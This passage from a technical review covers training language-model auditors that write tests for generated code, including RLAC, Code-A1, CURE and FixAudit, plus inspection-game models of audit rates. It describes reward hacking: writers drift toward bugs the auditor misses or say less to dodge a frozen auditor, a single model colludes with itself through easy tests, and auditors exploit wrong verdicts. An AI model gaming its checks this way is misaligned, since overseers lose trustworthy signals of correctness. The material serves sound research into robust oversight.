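On TACO, choosing programs by their test results added about 4 points before training and 11 after. On LiveCodeBench, it added 14 points before training and 12 after, so the higher final score there came from better programs rather than a larger gain from testing. However, the gain from testing could shrink simply because the code-writing model improves. When Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only to write code, its own tests added 2.5 points on LiveCodeBench. With TCS, the tests added 6.8 points, so training the auditor did help.

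Much of the model's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones comes from the second stage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with only the first-stage reward solved about as many TACO problems on a single attempt as the full method. But when the task was to choose among 16 programs, the model's own tests improved the result by only 0.9 points over the benchmark's public test alone, compared with 3.1 points after both stages.

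Voting in this way tolerates some bad tests. The test that expects 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4] fails both versions of `median`, so it doesn't change which one ranks higher. Only a test like the one that expects 3 favours the flawed version. Xu and colleagues derive a limit on the probability of choosing a wrong program, assuming that at least one candidate is correct and that the tests are independent:

P(wrong choice) ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

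Here N is the number of programs and K is the number of tests. The soundness error α is the probability that a test is unsound. The counterexample rate δ is the probability that a test is sound and breaks the wrong program that is hardest to break. The result applies only if δ is greater than α. The first stage is meant to lower α and the second to raise δ.

The formula shows why both properties matter, but it gives no useful guarantee for the experiments. With 16 programs and a margin δ − α of 0.3, keeping the limit below 5% would take 127 tests. The TACO experiments used 16 tests, which puts the limit above 100%. In practice, selection worked much better than this worst case. Using four tests per program instead of one raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 36.43% on TACO and 50.53% on LiveCodeBench.

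### When no reference solution is available

An adjudicator with a reference solution can correct the auditor's mistakes as well as catch them. When Li and colleagues replaced ATGen's expected outputs with the reference's, about 48% of the inputs exposed a bug, compared with the 36% or 37% of tests that worked as written.

Without a reference, any unsound test, meaning one with a wrong expected output, makes a correct program appear defective, so the auditor's false-alarm rate on correct code equals its rate of unsound tests. About a quarter of ATGen's tests were unsound. If that rate also held for correct programs and one program in ten were defective, false alarms would outnumber detections by about six to one. ATGen also cannot abstain, because its prompt always describes the program as buggy and requires a failing test.

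Gan and colleagues warn that tests with wrong expected outputs can also mislead a model that uses them to repair code, and they recommend further checks before anyone relies on such tests in safety-critical software. A working exploit of a security flaw avoids this problem because it needs no predicted output.

Even a reference solution doesn't always show whether a test has found a real bug. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, points out that checking against a reference assumes that the reference meets the requirement and that the test ignores incidental behaviour. If a task has several acceptable answers, such as finding any shortest route between two points, a correct program can return a different answer from the reference. Requiring identical outputs would then reward the auditor for reporting a bug that isn't there.

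### Faults in accepted test suites

Two OpenAI audits from 2026 show how often accepted tests get this wrong. The first examined SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real Python issues on which stronger tests had already rejected about a fifth of passing patches, and was reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it in the benchmark. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, and OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve each of the 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each audited problem.

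They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of those 138 problems (59.4%). Because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, this percentage is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the full set, so at least that share has a serious fault.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced an implementation detail that the task did not require. One task was to make a diagram tool in the pylint project read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task did not mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. For example, the accepted fix for a root-finding function in the mathematics library sympy resolved three separate issues, and its tests covered all three, but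 the task description included only one.

The accepted fix passes all these tests, so checking them against it would not reveal that they reject other correct programs. A test is sound only if every correct program passes it, and the accepted fix is just one such program. An auditor trained on repository code and rewarded for agreeing with the accepted fix could therefore learn to write tests that require the same function names as the fix.

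OpenAI's first audit recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. After AI agents reviewed them, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

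The second audit also looked for the opposite fault, tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agent-assisted review labelled 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks as having this fault, and weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of tasks. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

Faulty test suites also affect an auditor's training data, because ATGen and TCS both use test suites to decide which programs are defective. If an unsound suite rejects a correct program, the auditor has to look for a bug that doesn't exist. If a weak suite accepts a defective program, TCS leaves out the kind of subtle bug that the auditor most needs to train on. Contest problems have more precise specifications than repository issues, but Xu and colleagues still kept only 6,318 of TACO's 25,433 problems, those that had at least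 50 tests and a submitted solution that passed them all.

### Why train an auditor if a reference already exists?

Even if training needs a reference solution, an auditor is still useful because the reference is available only in training. Someone who asks a model for new software rarely has a correct version to compare it with. Where a reference does exist, finding a bug by comparison still requires inputs on which the two programs disagree. The hope is that the auditor learns from solved problems to recognise where a program is likely to break and to work out the right answer for that case, and that it can then do both on unsolved problems.

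The LiveCodeBench results are evidence that it does. Xu and colleagues evaluated the model on problems published from August 2024 onwards, later than the training set, and it chose among its programs without seeing a reference. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on APPS, another set of programming problems. With ten tests per problem, the programs chosen using ATGen's tests were correct 35.00% of the time, compared with 30.67% for UTGen's tests and 38.33% for human-written tests. Using more than ten tests improved the results little.

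A trained auditor can also help with code from other models. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter tester and used its tests to choose among 16 programs written by GPT-4o-mini. The tester was a black-box auditor, so it wrote its tests without seeing the programs. On Codeforces contest problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 12.0% in a single attempt, 13.5% when it used its own tests to choose a program, and 21.2% when it used the trained tester's tests. Across five benchmarks, using the trained tester's tests instead of GPT-4o-mini's own raised the score by an average of 5.5 percentage points. For the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was only 1.8 points.

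Choosing the best of 16 programs is easier than proving a bug in one, because the correct programs only have to pass more tests than the others. A person reviewing a single program needs the particular test to be right. Fewer than one in ten of ATGen's tests on TestCase-Eval was both sound and discriminating, although the benchmark is hard and training had roughly doubled the rate. Curated tests also remain hard to beat. With the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues solved 45.99% of LiveCodeBench problems by filtering 32 programs with the public tests, which averaged fewer than three per problem, and 43.01% by filtering with 32 tests generated by the model.

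Training a writer with the auditor's tests as the only measure of correctness is more demanding, because the writer will learn the wrong behaviour if the tests are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, for 150 steps each time, once with accepted tests as the reward and once with tests from their 4-billion-parameter tester. The model improved by similar amounts in both runs. Li and colleagues found that training with ATGen's tests produced a better writer than training with UTGen's, but they did not compare the result with training on human-written tests.

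Wang and colleagues' method needs no reference code, as they say, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* notes that it still depends on accepted tests to label the writer's programs as right or wrong while the tester is learning. All these experiments used contest problems or short functions, where a program can check the output for each input. They don't show how well an auditor would work out the expected behaviour from incomplete descriptions like those OpenAI found in its benchmarks.

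## Training the writer and the auditor together

The auditors described so far learned from a writer's mistakes, but their findings did not lower the writer's reward. In adversarial joint training, a confirmed bug raises the auditor's reward and lowers the writer's. The writer should learn to avoid the bugs the auditor can find, and the auditor then has to find different ones.

### From passing every check to a game

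*RLAC* derives this arrangement from the ordinary definition of a correct program. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if program a, written for task s, passes check c, and 0 if it fails. A program is correct if it passes every check in C(s), the set of all checks that apply to the task, so the product of all the R values must be 1. Each value is either 0 or 1, which makes the product equal to the smallest value:

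∏ R(s, a, c) = min R(s, a, c), over all c in C(s)

The flawed `median` passes on [3, 1, 2] and [5] but fails on [1, 2, 3, 4], so its values are 1, 1 and 0. The product and the minimum are both 0. The average would be two-thirds, which would give the program credit for the cases it gets right.

Training should therefore look for the writer W that maximises the expected minimum:

max over W of E[ min over c of R(s, a, c) ], with a drawn from W(·|s)

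Computing the minimum means finding a failing input whenever there is one, and nobody can try every input. *RLAC* gives the search to an auditor A, which reads the task and the program and proposes a check:

max over W, min over A, of E[ R(s, a, c) ], with a drawn from W(·|s) and c drawn from A(·|s, a)

Training has become a game in which the writer tries to raise this number and the auditor tries to lower it.

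The two objectives agree only if the auditor finds a failing check whenever one exists. If it finds one in only 40% of defective programs, a defective program receives an average reward of 0.6 instead of the intended 0. Correct programs still receive more, but the writer can also raise its reward by shifting towards the kinds of bug the auditor tends to miss.

The derivation also assumes that the adjudicator's verdicts are correct. One wrong verdict against a correct program lowers the minimum to 0, and an auditor trained to lower it will learn to look for such verdicts. If the task doesn't mention empty lists, for example, the reference might return nothing for `median([])` while an otherwise correct program stops with an error. The auditor could then be rewarded for that input without finding a bug.

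### One round of RLAC

For its coding experiments, *RLAC* uses 2,000 of the roughly 22,000 problems in AceCode-87K-hard. The writer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, produces eight programs for each problem. The auditor reads each program and proposes two inputs that might break it, but doesn't have to predict the right output.

The dataset has no reference solutions, so the adjudicator uses substitutes written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, filtered to keep those that scored almost perfectly on the dataset's tests. It runs the auditor's input on a substitute and on the writer's program, and confirms a bug if the outputs differ or the writer's program crashes. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct is also one of the two writers in the experiments. If the substitute and the writer's program contain the same misunderstanding, their outputs match and the adjudicator misses the bug.

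Each model then gets its own DPO update. Suppose the writer produced the flawed `median`, a correct version, and a version that averages the middle two elements without sorting first. The auditor tests all three on [1, 2, 3, 4]. Only the flawed version fails, so the writer's update makes the other two more likely relative to it, even though the one that doesn't sort is also wrong.

Each of the auditor's pairs is two checks on the same program. For the unsorted version, [4, 1, 3, 2] exposes the bug and [1, 2, 3, 4] does not, so the update favours the first. If both checks expose a bug, or neither does, the auditor learns nothing from that program. The next round starts with new programs and new checks from the updated models.

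The table gives the average of nine benchmark scores for two versions of the writer:

| Training | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Dataset's own tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

Training with RLAC produces scores 0.9 and 0.7 points higher than training on the dataset's tests. On LiveCodeBench, however, the base version scored 28.7 both before and after RLAC training.

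RLAC reduced the number of test runs per problem by a little under three-quarters, from roughly 357 with the dataset's tests to 96. The paper reports a 97.5% reduction because it compares total runs, which fell from 7.86 million to 192,000, but RLAC also trained on about an eleventh as many problems. Neither figure includes the compute needed to run and train a second 7-billion-parameter model, which could easily exceed the compute needed to execute short Python tests.

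*RLAC* includes one experiment with an unreliable adjudicator, which returned random verdicts while the model trained on writing biographies rather than code. The share of correct facts ended at 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. Random verdicts contain no information, so the result does not show how many wrong verdicts a coding run could tolerate.

### Code-A1 and its two rewards

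*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the writer and the auditor and bases their rewards on pass rates. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who trained the black-box tester.) *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, which also trains a test-writing model against a code-writing one.

Both Code-A1 models start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder checkpoint, at 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters, and train on 9,688 hard problems with reference solutions. The auditor first learns the test format through supervised training. For each problem, the writer then produces eight programs, and the auditor reads each one and writes eight suites of five tests.

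A test is valid if the reference solution runs on its input, it doesn't duplicate another test in the suite, and its expected output is correct. If only the expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test. The auditor loses some validity reward, but the writer's code still has to pass the corrected test.

The system also stores past failures, in what the paper calls a Mistake Book. Let P_new be the share of new tests that a program passes, P_old the share of stored tests for the same problem that it passes, and V the share of new tests that are valid. The rewards are

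R_writer = ½(P_old + P_new)

R_auditor = α · V + (1 − α) · ½(P_old − P_new + 1)

For the writer, P_new is averaged over the eight suites. If the store has nothing for a problem, the writer's reward is P_new, and 1 − P_new replaces the last term in the auditor's reward. The weight α sets the balance between valid tests and difficult ones, and is 0.5 in the main experiments.

Suppose a program passes half the stored tests and two of five new tests, four of which were valid as written. For this suite, the writer's reward is ½(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.45, and the auditor's is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.675.

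Unlike the minimum in RLAC, these pass rates give partial credit, so a program that fails one test in five still scores 0.8 on the new tests. This gives GRPO more differences in score to learn from, but it also rewards programs that the auditor has shown to be wrong.

The P_old term in the auditor's reward probably does less than the paper suggests to favour tests that are harder than earlier ones. GRPO compares the eight suites written for one program, and they all share the same P_old, so the term cancels out. The remaining effect is a smaller weight on difficulty, because P_new counts half as much as it did when the store was empty.

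The writers' average scores on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, three sets of programming problems, were as follows:

| Writer | Untrained | Dataset's tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

The margins over training on the dataset's tests are 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 points, so most of the improvement at every size comes from reinforcement learning with tests of some kind. *Code-A1* calls the dataset's tests human-annotated, but they appear to come with the training set, KodCode, which its creators describe as synthetic, so models may have written many of them. The safer reading is that an auditor can replace an existing test suite in training without loss, as long as reference solutions are available.

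The auditor improved too. Its main score is the share of its tests that are correct multiplied by the share of small planted faults they catch. After training, the 3-billion-parameter auditor scored 15.29, above the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's 14.72. But a single model trained in both roles scored 15.09, so a separate opponent added little to the auditor's ability to write tests.

The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, used only the smallest model:

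| Version | Writer's average | Auditor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Auditor does not read the code | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| No store of past failures | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| Auditor does not predict outputs | 56.59 | 2.43 |

The auditor's access to the code matters most for the writer's performance. Without it, Code-A1 produces a worse writer than training on the dataset's tests does. Removing the auditor's predicted outputs barely affects the writer, because the reference solution can supply them, but the auditor would then be of little use on code without a reference solution.

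The validity weight, α, matters for similar reasons. With α = 0, the auditor got no reward for correct expected outputs, its training became unstable, and its score fell to 3.94. When it was rewarded only for validity (α = 1), it produced trivial tests from which the writer learned little.

In the threeSum problem, a program must find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The writer's program sorts the list and moves two pointers inward from its ends. After a match, it moves both pointers by one but doesn't skip repeated values. A useful test is the list [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, because the program returns [-2, 1, 1] twice.

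The program passed the dataset's tests and the untrained auditor's tests. One of the untrained auditor's tests, [0, 0, 0, 0], nearly exposed the bug, but with four zeros the pointers meet before a second match. After training, the auditor generated the list that exposes the bug, along with variations such as [-4, 2, 2, 2, 2]. All eight of its tests contained repeated numbers, so they targeted a real weakness. This example shows how targeted tests can work, but it is a single case chosen for the paper.

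### Frozen and adapting auditors

Updating the auditor takes computing time, but a frozen auditor can become less effective. In *RLAC*, the share of a frozen auditor's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the updated auditor's share stayed above 39%.

The paper attributes the frozen auditor's falling detection rate to the writer simplifying or shortening its programs to avoid the auditor's tests, which had narrowed to minor variations on earlier ones. A falling rate could also mean that the writer was making fewer mistakes, and its HumanEval score did rise slightly, from 91.5% to 92.1%. The writer trained against the adapting auditor reached 93.3%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these scores correspond to about 150, 151 and 153 correct programs, and a difference of two between the trained writers is little evidence that adaptation produces better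 code. The detection rates and the narrowing of the frozen auditor's tests are more informative.

The biography experiment shows this kind of avoidance more clearly. Before training, the model wrote 19.62 correct facts and 12.08 incorrect ones per biography. After training against a frozen auditor, it wrote 17.77 correct and 3.77 incorrect, so it reduced its errors partly by saying less. After training against an adapting auditor, it wrote 21.58 correct and 4.84 incorrect. The model trained against the frozen auditor had the higher share of correct facts, 0.825 compared with 0.817, so it would look better by that measure alone.

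An experiment in *Code-A1* suggests that a fixed target can still work well if the tests are good. A new writer trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished 1.5-billion-parameter auditor averaged 56.75, compared with 56.95 for the writer trained jointly with the auditor. Training on tests from the untrained auditor led to an average of 55.40. The fixed tests from the finished auditor therefore gave the writer nearly all the benefit of joint training, although joint training had first produced the auditor that wrote them.

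These results don't necessarily conflict. Code-A1's runs lasted only 111 steps, which may be too few for a writer to exploit the gaps in a fixed test suite. A frozen auditor may be adequate for a short run and become less reliable the longer the writer trains against it.

### One model in both roles

CURE, the system in which Wang and colleagues trained their black-box tester, uses one set of weights to write programs and to test them. This takes less memory than training two models, and the model might also learn from testing programs how to write them better. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on all 16 tests and on the accepted tests from the dataset.

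A program's reward is the number of accepted tests it passes, so the model's own tests never lower the writer's reward. The accepted tests also label each program correct or wrong, and these labels are used to score the generated tests. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes.

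If ten of 16 versions of `median` are correct and six have the flaw that affects even-length lists, a test that expects 2.5 from [1, 2, 3, 4] scores 6. A test that expects 3 from the same list scores -6, because only the flawed versions pass it. Tests that expect 2 from [3, 1, 2] and 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4] both score 0, because every version passes the first and fails the second.

Wang and colleagues compared the full reward rule with a simpler one that gave a reward of 1 for any test that all the correct programs passed. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests under the simpler rule and 36.5% under the full rule.

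CURE improved testing much more than coding. On Codeforces problems, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's tests with correct outputs rose from 20.7% to 82.3%. The model solved 12.1% of problems in a single attempt, up from 7.3%, and 25.9% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, up from 12.5%.

*Code-A1* argues that when one model plays both roles, it has to write its tests without seeing the code, as CURE's model does, because it could otherwise collude with itself. If the writer earns P_new and the auditor earns 1 − P_new, the two rewards always add up to 1, so whatever the model loses as an auditor by writing easy tests, it gains as a writer. A bonus for valid tests then makes easy tests more rewarding overall, since they are the easiest to get right.

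The strength of this argument depends on how the rewards are used to update the model. If the writer's and auditor's rewards are combined, the model has a clear incentive to write easy tests. But if GRPO compares each test only with other tests, an easy test still earns less than one that finds a bug, even if it raises the writer's reward. The model also gains little from collusion when the writer's reward doesn't depend on the auditor's tests, as in CURE. The experiments don't settle the question, because the one-model version in *Code-A1* also couldn't read the code it was testing, and that could explain its results.

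In the max-min game, an auditor that can't read the code can miss bugs it would otherwise catch. RLAC's auditor chooses a check after seeing the program, so it can choose a different one for each bug. A black-box auditor has to choose without seeing the program. Suppose the writer produces two faulty versions of `median` equally often. One fails on [1, 2, 3, 4] but passes on [3, 1, 2]. The other doesn't sort its input, so it fails on [3, 1, 2] but passes on [1, 2, 3, 4]. An auditor that must pick one of these inputs in advance catches the bug half the time, while one that reads the program first can catch it every time.

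Tang and colleagues identify this as one of CURE's two limits. The other is that CURE can only choose among the programs it has generated, so even perfect tests won't help if every program is wrong. In their system, FixAudit, one model both repairs and audits programs. The auditor reads the code, but the model learns the two roles in separate stages and the repairer's reward comes from hidden tests, so the model can't increase its reward by auditing its own code leniently.

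In one audit, FixAudit's auditor checked a program that had to find the integer nearest to X that was not on a list of excluded numbers. The program considered only values greater than 0, although the task said the answer need not be positive. The auditor compared the program with the task and proposed the input X = 1 with 1 excluded. The correct answer is 0, because ties go to the smaller number, but the program returned 2. The repair changed one comparison from "greater than" to "greater than or equal to".

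FixAudit solved an average of 34.66% of problems on four benchmarks, compared with 23.13% for CURE in a run by Tang and colleagues. Both used the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and 20 model calls per problem. FixAudit's average fell to 30.04% when Tang and colleagues withheld the code from its auditor, so reading the code accounts for less than half of the gap. Repair and a supervised stage that taught the model to predict what programs do probably account for much of the rest. The comparison with CURE in *Code-A1* mostly reflects the starting models. Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter writer scored 70.72 and CURE's 14-billion-parameter model scored 68.05, but the writer had already scored 68.35 before any training.

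White-box auditors still make many mistakes. Of the FixAudit tests that Tang and colleagues could check against a reference, 24.4% were invalid on the APPS problems and 29.2% on CodeContests. When they required the repaired program to pass the auditor's test instead of treating the test as a hint, the average fell from 34.66% to 31.07%. RLAC and Code-A1 can penalize code for failing a test only because a reference supplies the correct output.

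### Keeping the two sides in balance

These systems also differ in when each model learns. Code-A1 computes both rewards from the same batch of test runs and updates both models at every step. RLAC updates the writer and then the auditor within each round, and CURE does the same with its two roles. FixAudit finishes training one role before starting the next, with 100 steps of reinforcement learning per stage. Tang and colleagues leave joint or alternating training to future work. None of these papers compares schedules on the same pair of models, so the best schedule is unknown.

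If both models are updated at every step, each has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing. Alternating long phases gives each model a steadier opponent, but the writer then trains against a frozen auditor for a whole phase. In RLAC, a frozen auditor's detection rate dropped noticeably after three rounds.

A more basic problem arises when one side becomes too strong, because neither GRPO nor DPO can learn from a group of outputs that all fail. If each program has a 5% chance of surviving the audit, all the programs in a group of eight fail about two-thirds of the time. The auditor has the same problem when the writer's bugs are too hard to find, as happened early in TCS.

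FixAudit runs each of its auditor's tests on the target program and on other attempted repairs of the same problem, which gives the auditor more chances to earn a reward. A valid test earns 0.5 for each program it breaks, including the target. This encourages tests for common mistakes, though a test that breaks two other programs but not the target earns twice as much as one that breaks only the target. Without the reward for breaking other programs, the average score fell from 34.66% to 32.34%.

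Code-A1 trains the auditor on the most informative comparisons. Of the eight programs for each problem, it uses only the one whose test suites received the most varied rewards. Requiring the auditor to predict outputs also discourages it from writing complicated inputs, since it gets a lower reward if it can't work out the answer. Other researchers adjust the reward values during training or use several auditors.

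A weak auditor can also do harm. In *RLAC*, the share of correct facts in the biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model at first fell slightly, from 0.653 to 0.641. The paper attributes this drop to the auditor, which was still raising minor or mistaken objections. The share later rose to 0.889.

The writer can also forget. Once the writer has learned to handle even-length lists, the auditor gets no more reward for testing them and stops. If later updates bring the bug back, the auditor may miss it. Code-A1's store is meant to prevent this. Each failed test goes into the store with a count, which rises when a program fails the test again and falls when one passes. The system deletes the test when the count reaches zero. The store begins to have an effect at step 38, when training returns to problems it has already seen.

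Without the store, the 1.5-billion-parameter writer's score fell from 72.69% to 69.66% on HumanEval+ but rose slightly on MBPP+, from 63.33% to 63.94%. *Code-A1* attributes the overall drop to forgetting. The store also increases the number of tests run on each program, so the program's reward depends less on which tests the auditor happened to write that time. Some of the benefit could come from this steadier reward. Replaying old tests that the writer had always passed would help to separate the two effects.

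## How the chance and cost of detection shape the writer's incentives

In RLAC's max-min game, the auditor checks every program, so a bug goes undetected only when the check misses it. An auditor may also check only some programs because checking takes computing time, or stay silent because a mistaken report would lower its reward. Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton use a model from the economics of law enforcement to study how the auditor's and writer's rewards affect how often the auditor checks and how often the writer submits bad code.

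### Crime and inspection

*Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats law enforcement as a problem of economic policy. An offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. Public spending on police and courts affects the chance of getting caught, and the law sets the punishment. Because enforcement costs money, the policy with the lowest total cost to society leaves some crime in place (Fleury, 2019, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*).

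In Becker's model, the public chooses the probability of detection directly. In an inspection game, that probability depends on an inspector with its own interests. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), these games began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. The inspector has limited resources, and the other side may try to conceal a violation. In the simplest version, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect, each without first seeing the other's choice.

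Agarwal and colleagues treat the writer as the possible offender and the auditor as the inspector. But "incentive" here means only what training makes more likely, as Hazan (2026), one of the study's four authors, stresses in the post *alignment as equilibrium design*.

### The two margins

Let p be the probability that the writer does correct work and q the probability that the auditor audits it. The other symbols are rewards and costs:

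| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Writer's reward if an audit finds the work correct, or if there is no audit | 1 |
| r_M | Writer's reward if an audit finds a defect | −1 |
| Ω | Writer's extra gain from defective work | 0.5 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching a defect | 1 |
| r_fp | Auditor's loss from auditing correct work | 1 |
| r_audit | Cost of any audit | 0.2 |

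Ω (omega) stands for a pull towards bad work left over from the writer's earlier training. For example, if people rated confident answers above admissions of uncertainty, the writer may be more likely to submit a plausible wrong program than to decline. Agarwal and colleagues assume this pull exists and can change over time, but they do not measure it.

Correct work earns the writer r_A with or without an audit. Defective work earns r_A if there is no audit and r_M if there is one, plus Ω in both cases. The writer's margin is the difference between the two:

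I_writer = r_A − [(1 − q)·r_A + q·r_M + Ω] = q(r_A − r_M) − Ω

When this number is positive, training makes correct work more likely, and when it is negative, training makes defective work more likely.

An auditor that doesn't audit earns nothing. If it does, it gains r_catch on defective work, loses r_fp on correct work and pays r_audit either way, so its margin is

I_auditor = (1 − p)·r_catch − p·r_fp − r_audit = r_catch − r_audit − p(r_catch + r_fp)

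This description of an auditor is crude. It decides whether to audit without looking at the program, never misses a defect during an audit, and incurs the penalty r_fp for every audit of correct work, even if it raises no false alarm. A real auditor reads the code and can limit its reports to what looks suspicious.

Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when both margins are zero. Solving the auditor's equation for p and the writer's for q gives

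p* = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

q* = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

This is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomizes between its actions instead of always choosing the same one. It exists only if catching a defect is worth the cost of the audit and Ω is above zero but below r_A − r_M. If Ω were larger, the writer would gain from defective work even if every piece of work were audited.

With the example values, p* = 0.8/2 = 40% and q* = 0.5/2 = 25%. At an audit rate of 25%, the writer earns 1 from correct work and 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 = 1 from defective work. When 40% of the work is correct, the auditor earns 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0 from an audit, the same as from not auditing.

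### Why a harsher penalty leaves behaviour unchanged

Suppose a developer wants more than 40% of the work to be correct and lowers r_M from −1 to −3. At an audit rate of 25%, defective work then earns 0.5, so the writer does more correct work. But audits then find fewer defects and are no longer worth their cost, so the auditor audits less, which makes defective work attractive again. In the new equilibrium, the audit rate is 12.5% and 40% of the work is correct, as before.

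The formula for p* contains only the auditor's rewards because p* is the level of correct work at which auditing just breaks even. Changing what an audit earns moves that level:

| Change to the example | Correct work | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% |
| r_M lowered to −3 | 40% | 12.5% |
| r_catch raised to 3 | 70% | 25% |
| r_fp lowered to 0.2 | 67% | 25% |

The political scientist George Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about criminal penalties around 1990, and it is known as the paradox of penalties. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, generalises that when both sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. The laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues summarise, including Rauhut's, only partly support this. Higher punishments did reduce inspection, but offenders also responded to the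 penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

Training the two models may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose that 60% of the work is correct and the audit rate is 40%. The writer's margin is 0.3 and the auditor's is −0.4, so correct work increases and auditing declines. Once the audit rate drops below 25%, the writer's margin turns negative and correct work declines too. When the share of correct work falls below 40%, the auditor's margin turns positive and the audit rate rises. The two rates can keep circling the equilibrium in this way. Agarwal and colleagues cite results showing that common learning rules cycle in such games, and add that the available model weights might not be able to produce the equilibrium probabilities.

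Developers would most like correct work with no need for audits, but that state isn't stable either, because without audits defective work earns Ω more than correct work. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a reason to keep changing the rewards during training, hoping to hold the writer and auditor near a state they would not stay in on their own.

### Committing to an audit rate

In the table above, raising the auditor's reward for catching a bug improved the writer's work. Andreozzi (2004) concluded the opposite in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, where stronger incentives for inspectors lead to more offences. The two models differ in who moves first. Andreozzi's inspector is a Stackelberg leader, meaning it commits to a course of action before the other player responds.

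This can happen in the running example if the auditor also loses 0.6 for every defect it misses and announces its audit rate in advance. If it commits to slightly more than 25%, the writer submits only correct work, and the auditor loses an average of 0.30 per program on audits that find nothing. If it commits to slightly less than 25%, the writer submits only defective work, and the auditor catches about a quarter of it. With r_catch at 0.5, the auditor loses an average of 0.375 per program under this second policy, so it does better by deterring defective work. With r_catch at 1, it loses only 0.25 and does better by letting the writer submit defective work. If neither side could commit, the same increase in r_catch would raise the share of correct work from 43% to 54%.

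Reinforcement learning is closer to the version without commitment, because each update to the auditor is based on its rewards against the current writer and ignores how the writer will respond. The developer, however, can commit. Avenhaus and colleagues describe such leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and sticks to it, as a natural part of inspection games. If the developer requires audits of 30% of programs regardless of what they find, the writer's margin in the original example is 0.1 and training favours correct work. Harsher penalties then strengthen the incentive for correct work, as intended, because the audit rate can no longer fall in response. With r_M at −3, auditing 15% of programs gives the same margin.

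Agarwal and colleagues propose a scheme in which the auditor reads every submission and flags the suspicious ones, and a more expensive judge, such as a person, reviews everything flagged. The judge also reviews a share ρ of the unflagged submissions, chosen at random so that neither the writer nor the auditor can predict which ones. This random review can catch the writer's errors even if the auditor never flags anything, and a miss it uncovers can lower both models' rewards. Rahman, an economist they cite, keeps a monitor honest in a related way, by occasionally arranging violations for it to find.

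Random review alone may be too weak a deterrent. If the auditor flags nothing, ρ is 10% and the judge makes no mistakes, the writer's margin is 0.1(r_A − r_M) − 0.5, so r_M would have to be below −4 to favour correct work. The judge's errors weaken deterrence further. If the judge confirms a share t of real defects and wrongly condemns a share f of correct programs, then at a given audit rate the margin becomes

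I_writer = q(t − f)(r_A − r_M) − Ω

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the writer's break-even audit rate in the original example rises from 25% to 36%. The judge's mistakes can also make auditing worthwhile for the auditor even when every program is correct. This happens if one correct program in ten receives a bad verdict and the reward for a catch exceeds 11, because the auditor is rewarded for the false catches.

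### The coding experiment

In the coding experiment, Agarwal and colleagues ran every submission against the benchmarks' own tests instead of using the random-review scheme, so the training system had a correctness label for every program. The writer and auditor both started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct. The writer either submits a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the task and the program, then either writes one assertion intended to expose a bug or abstains.

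The formulas assume that the writer always submits something and can always choose to do correct work. Here the writer can also abstain, and a small model often can't solve a hard contest problem, so its realistic choices are to submit a wrong solution or nothing.

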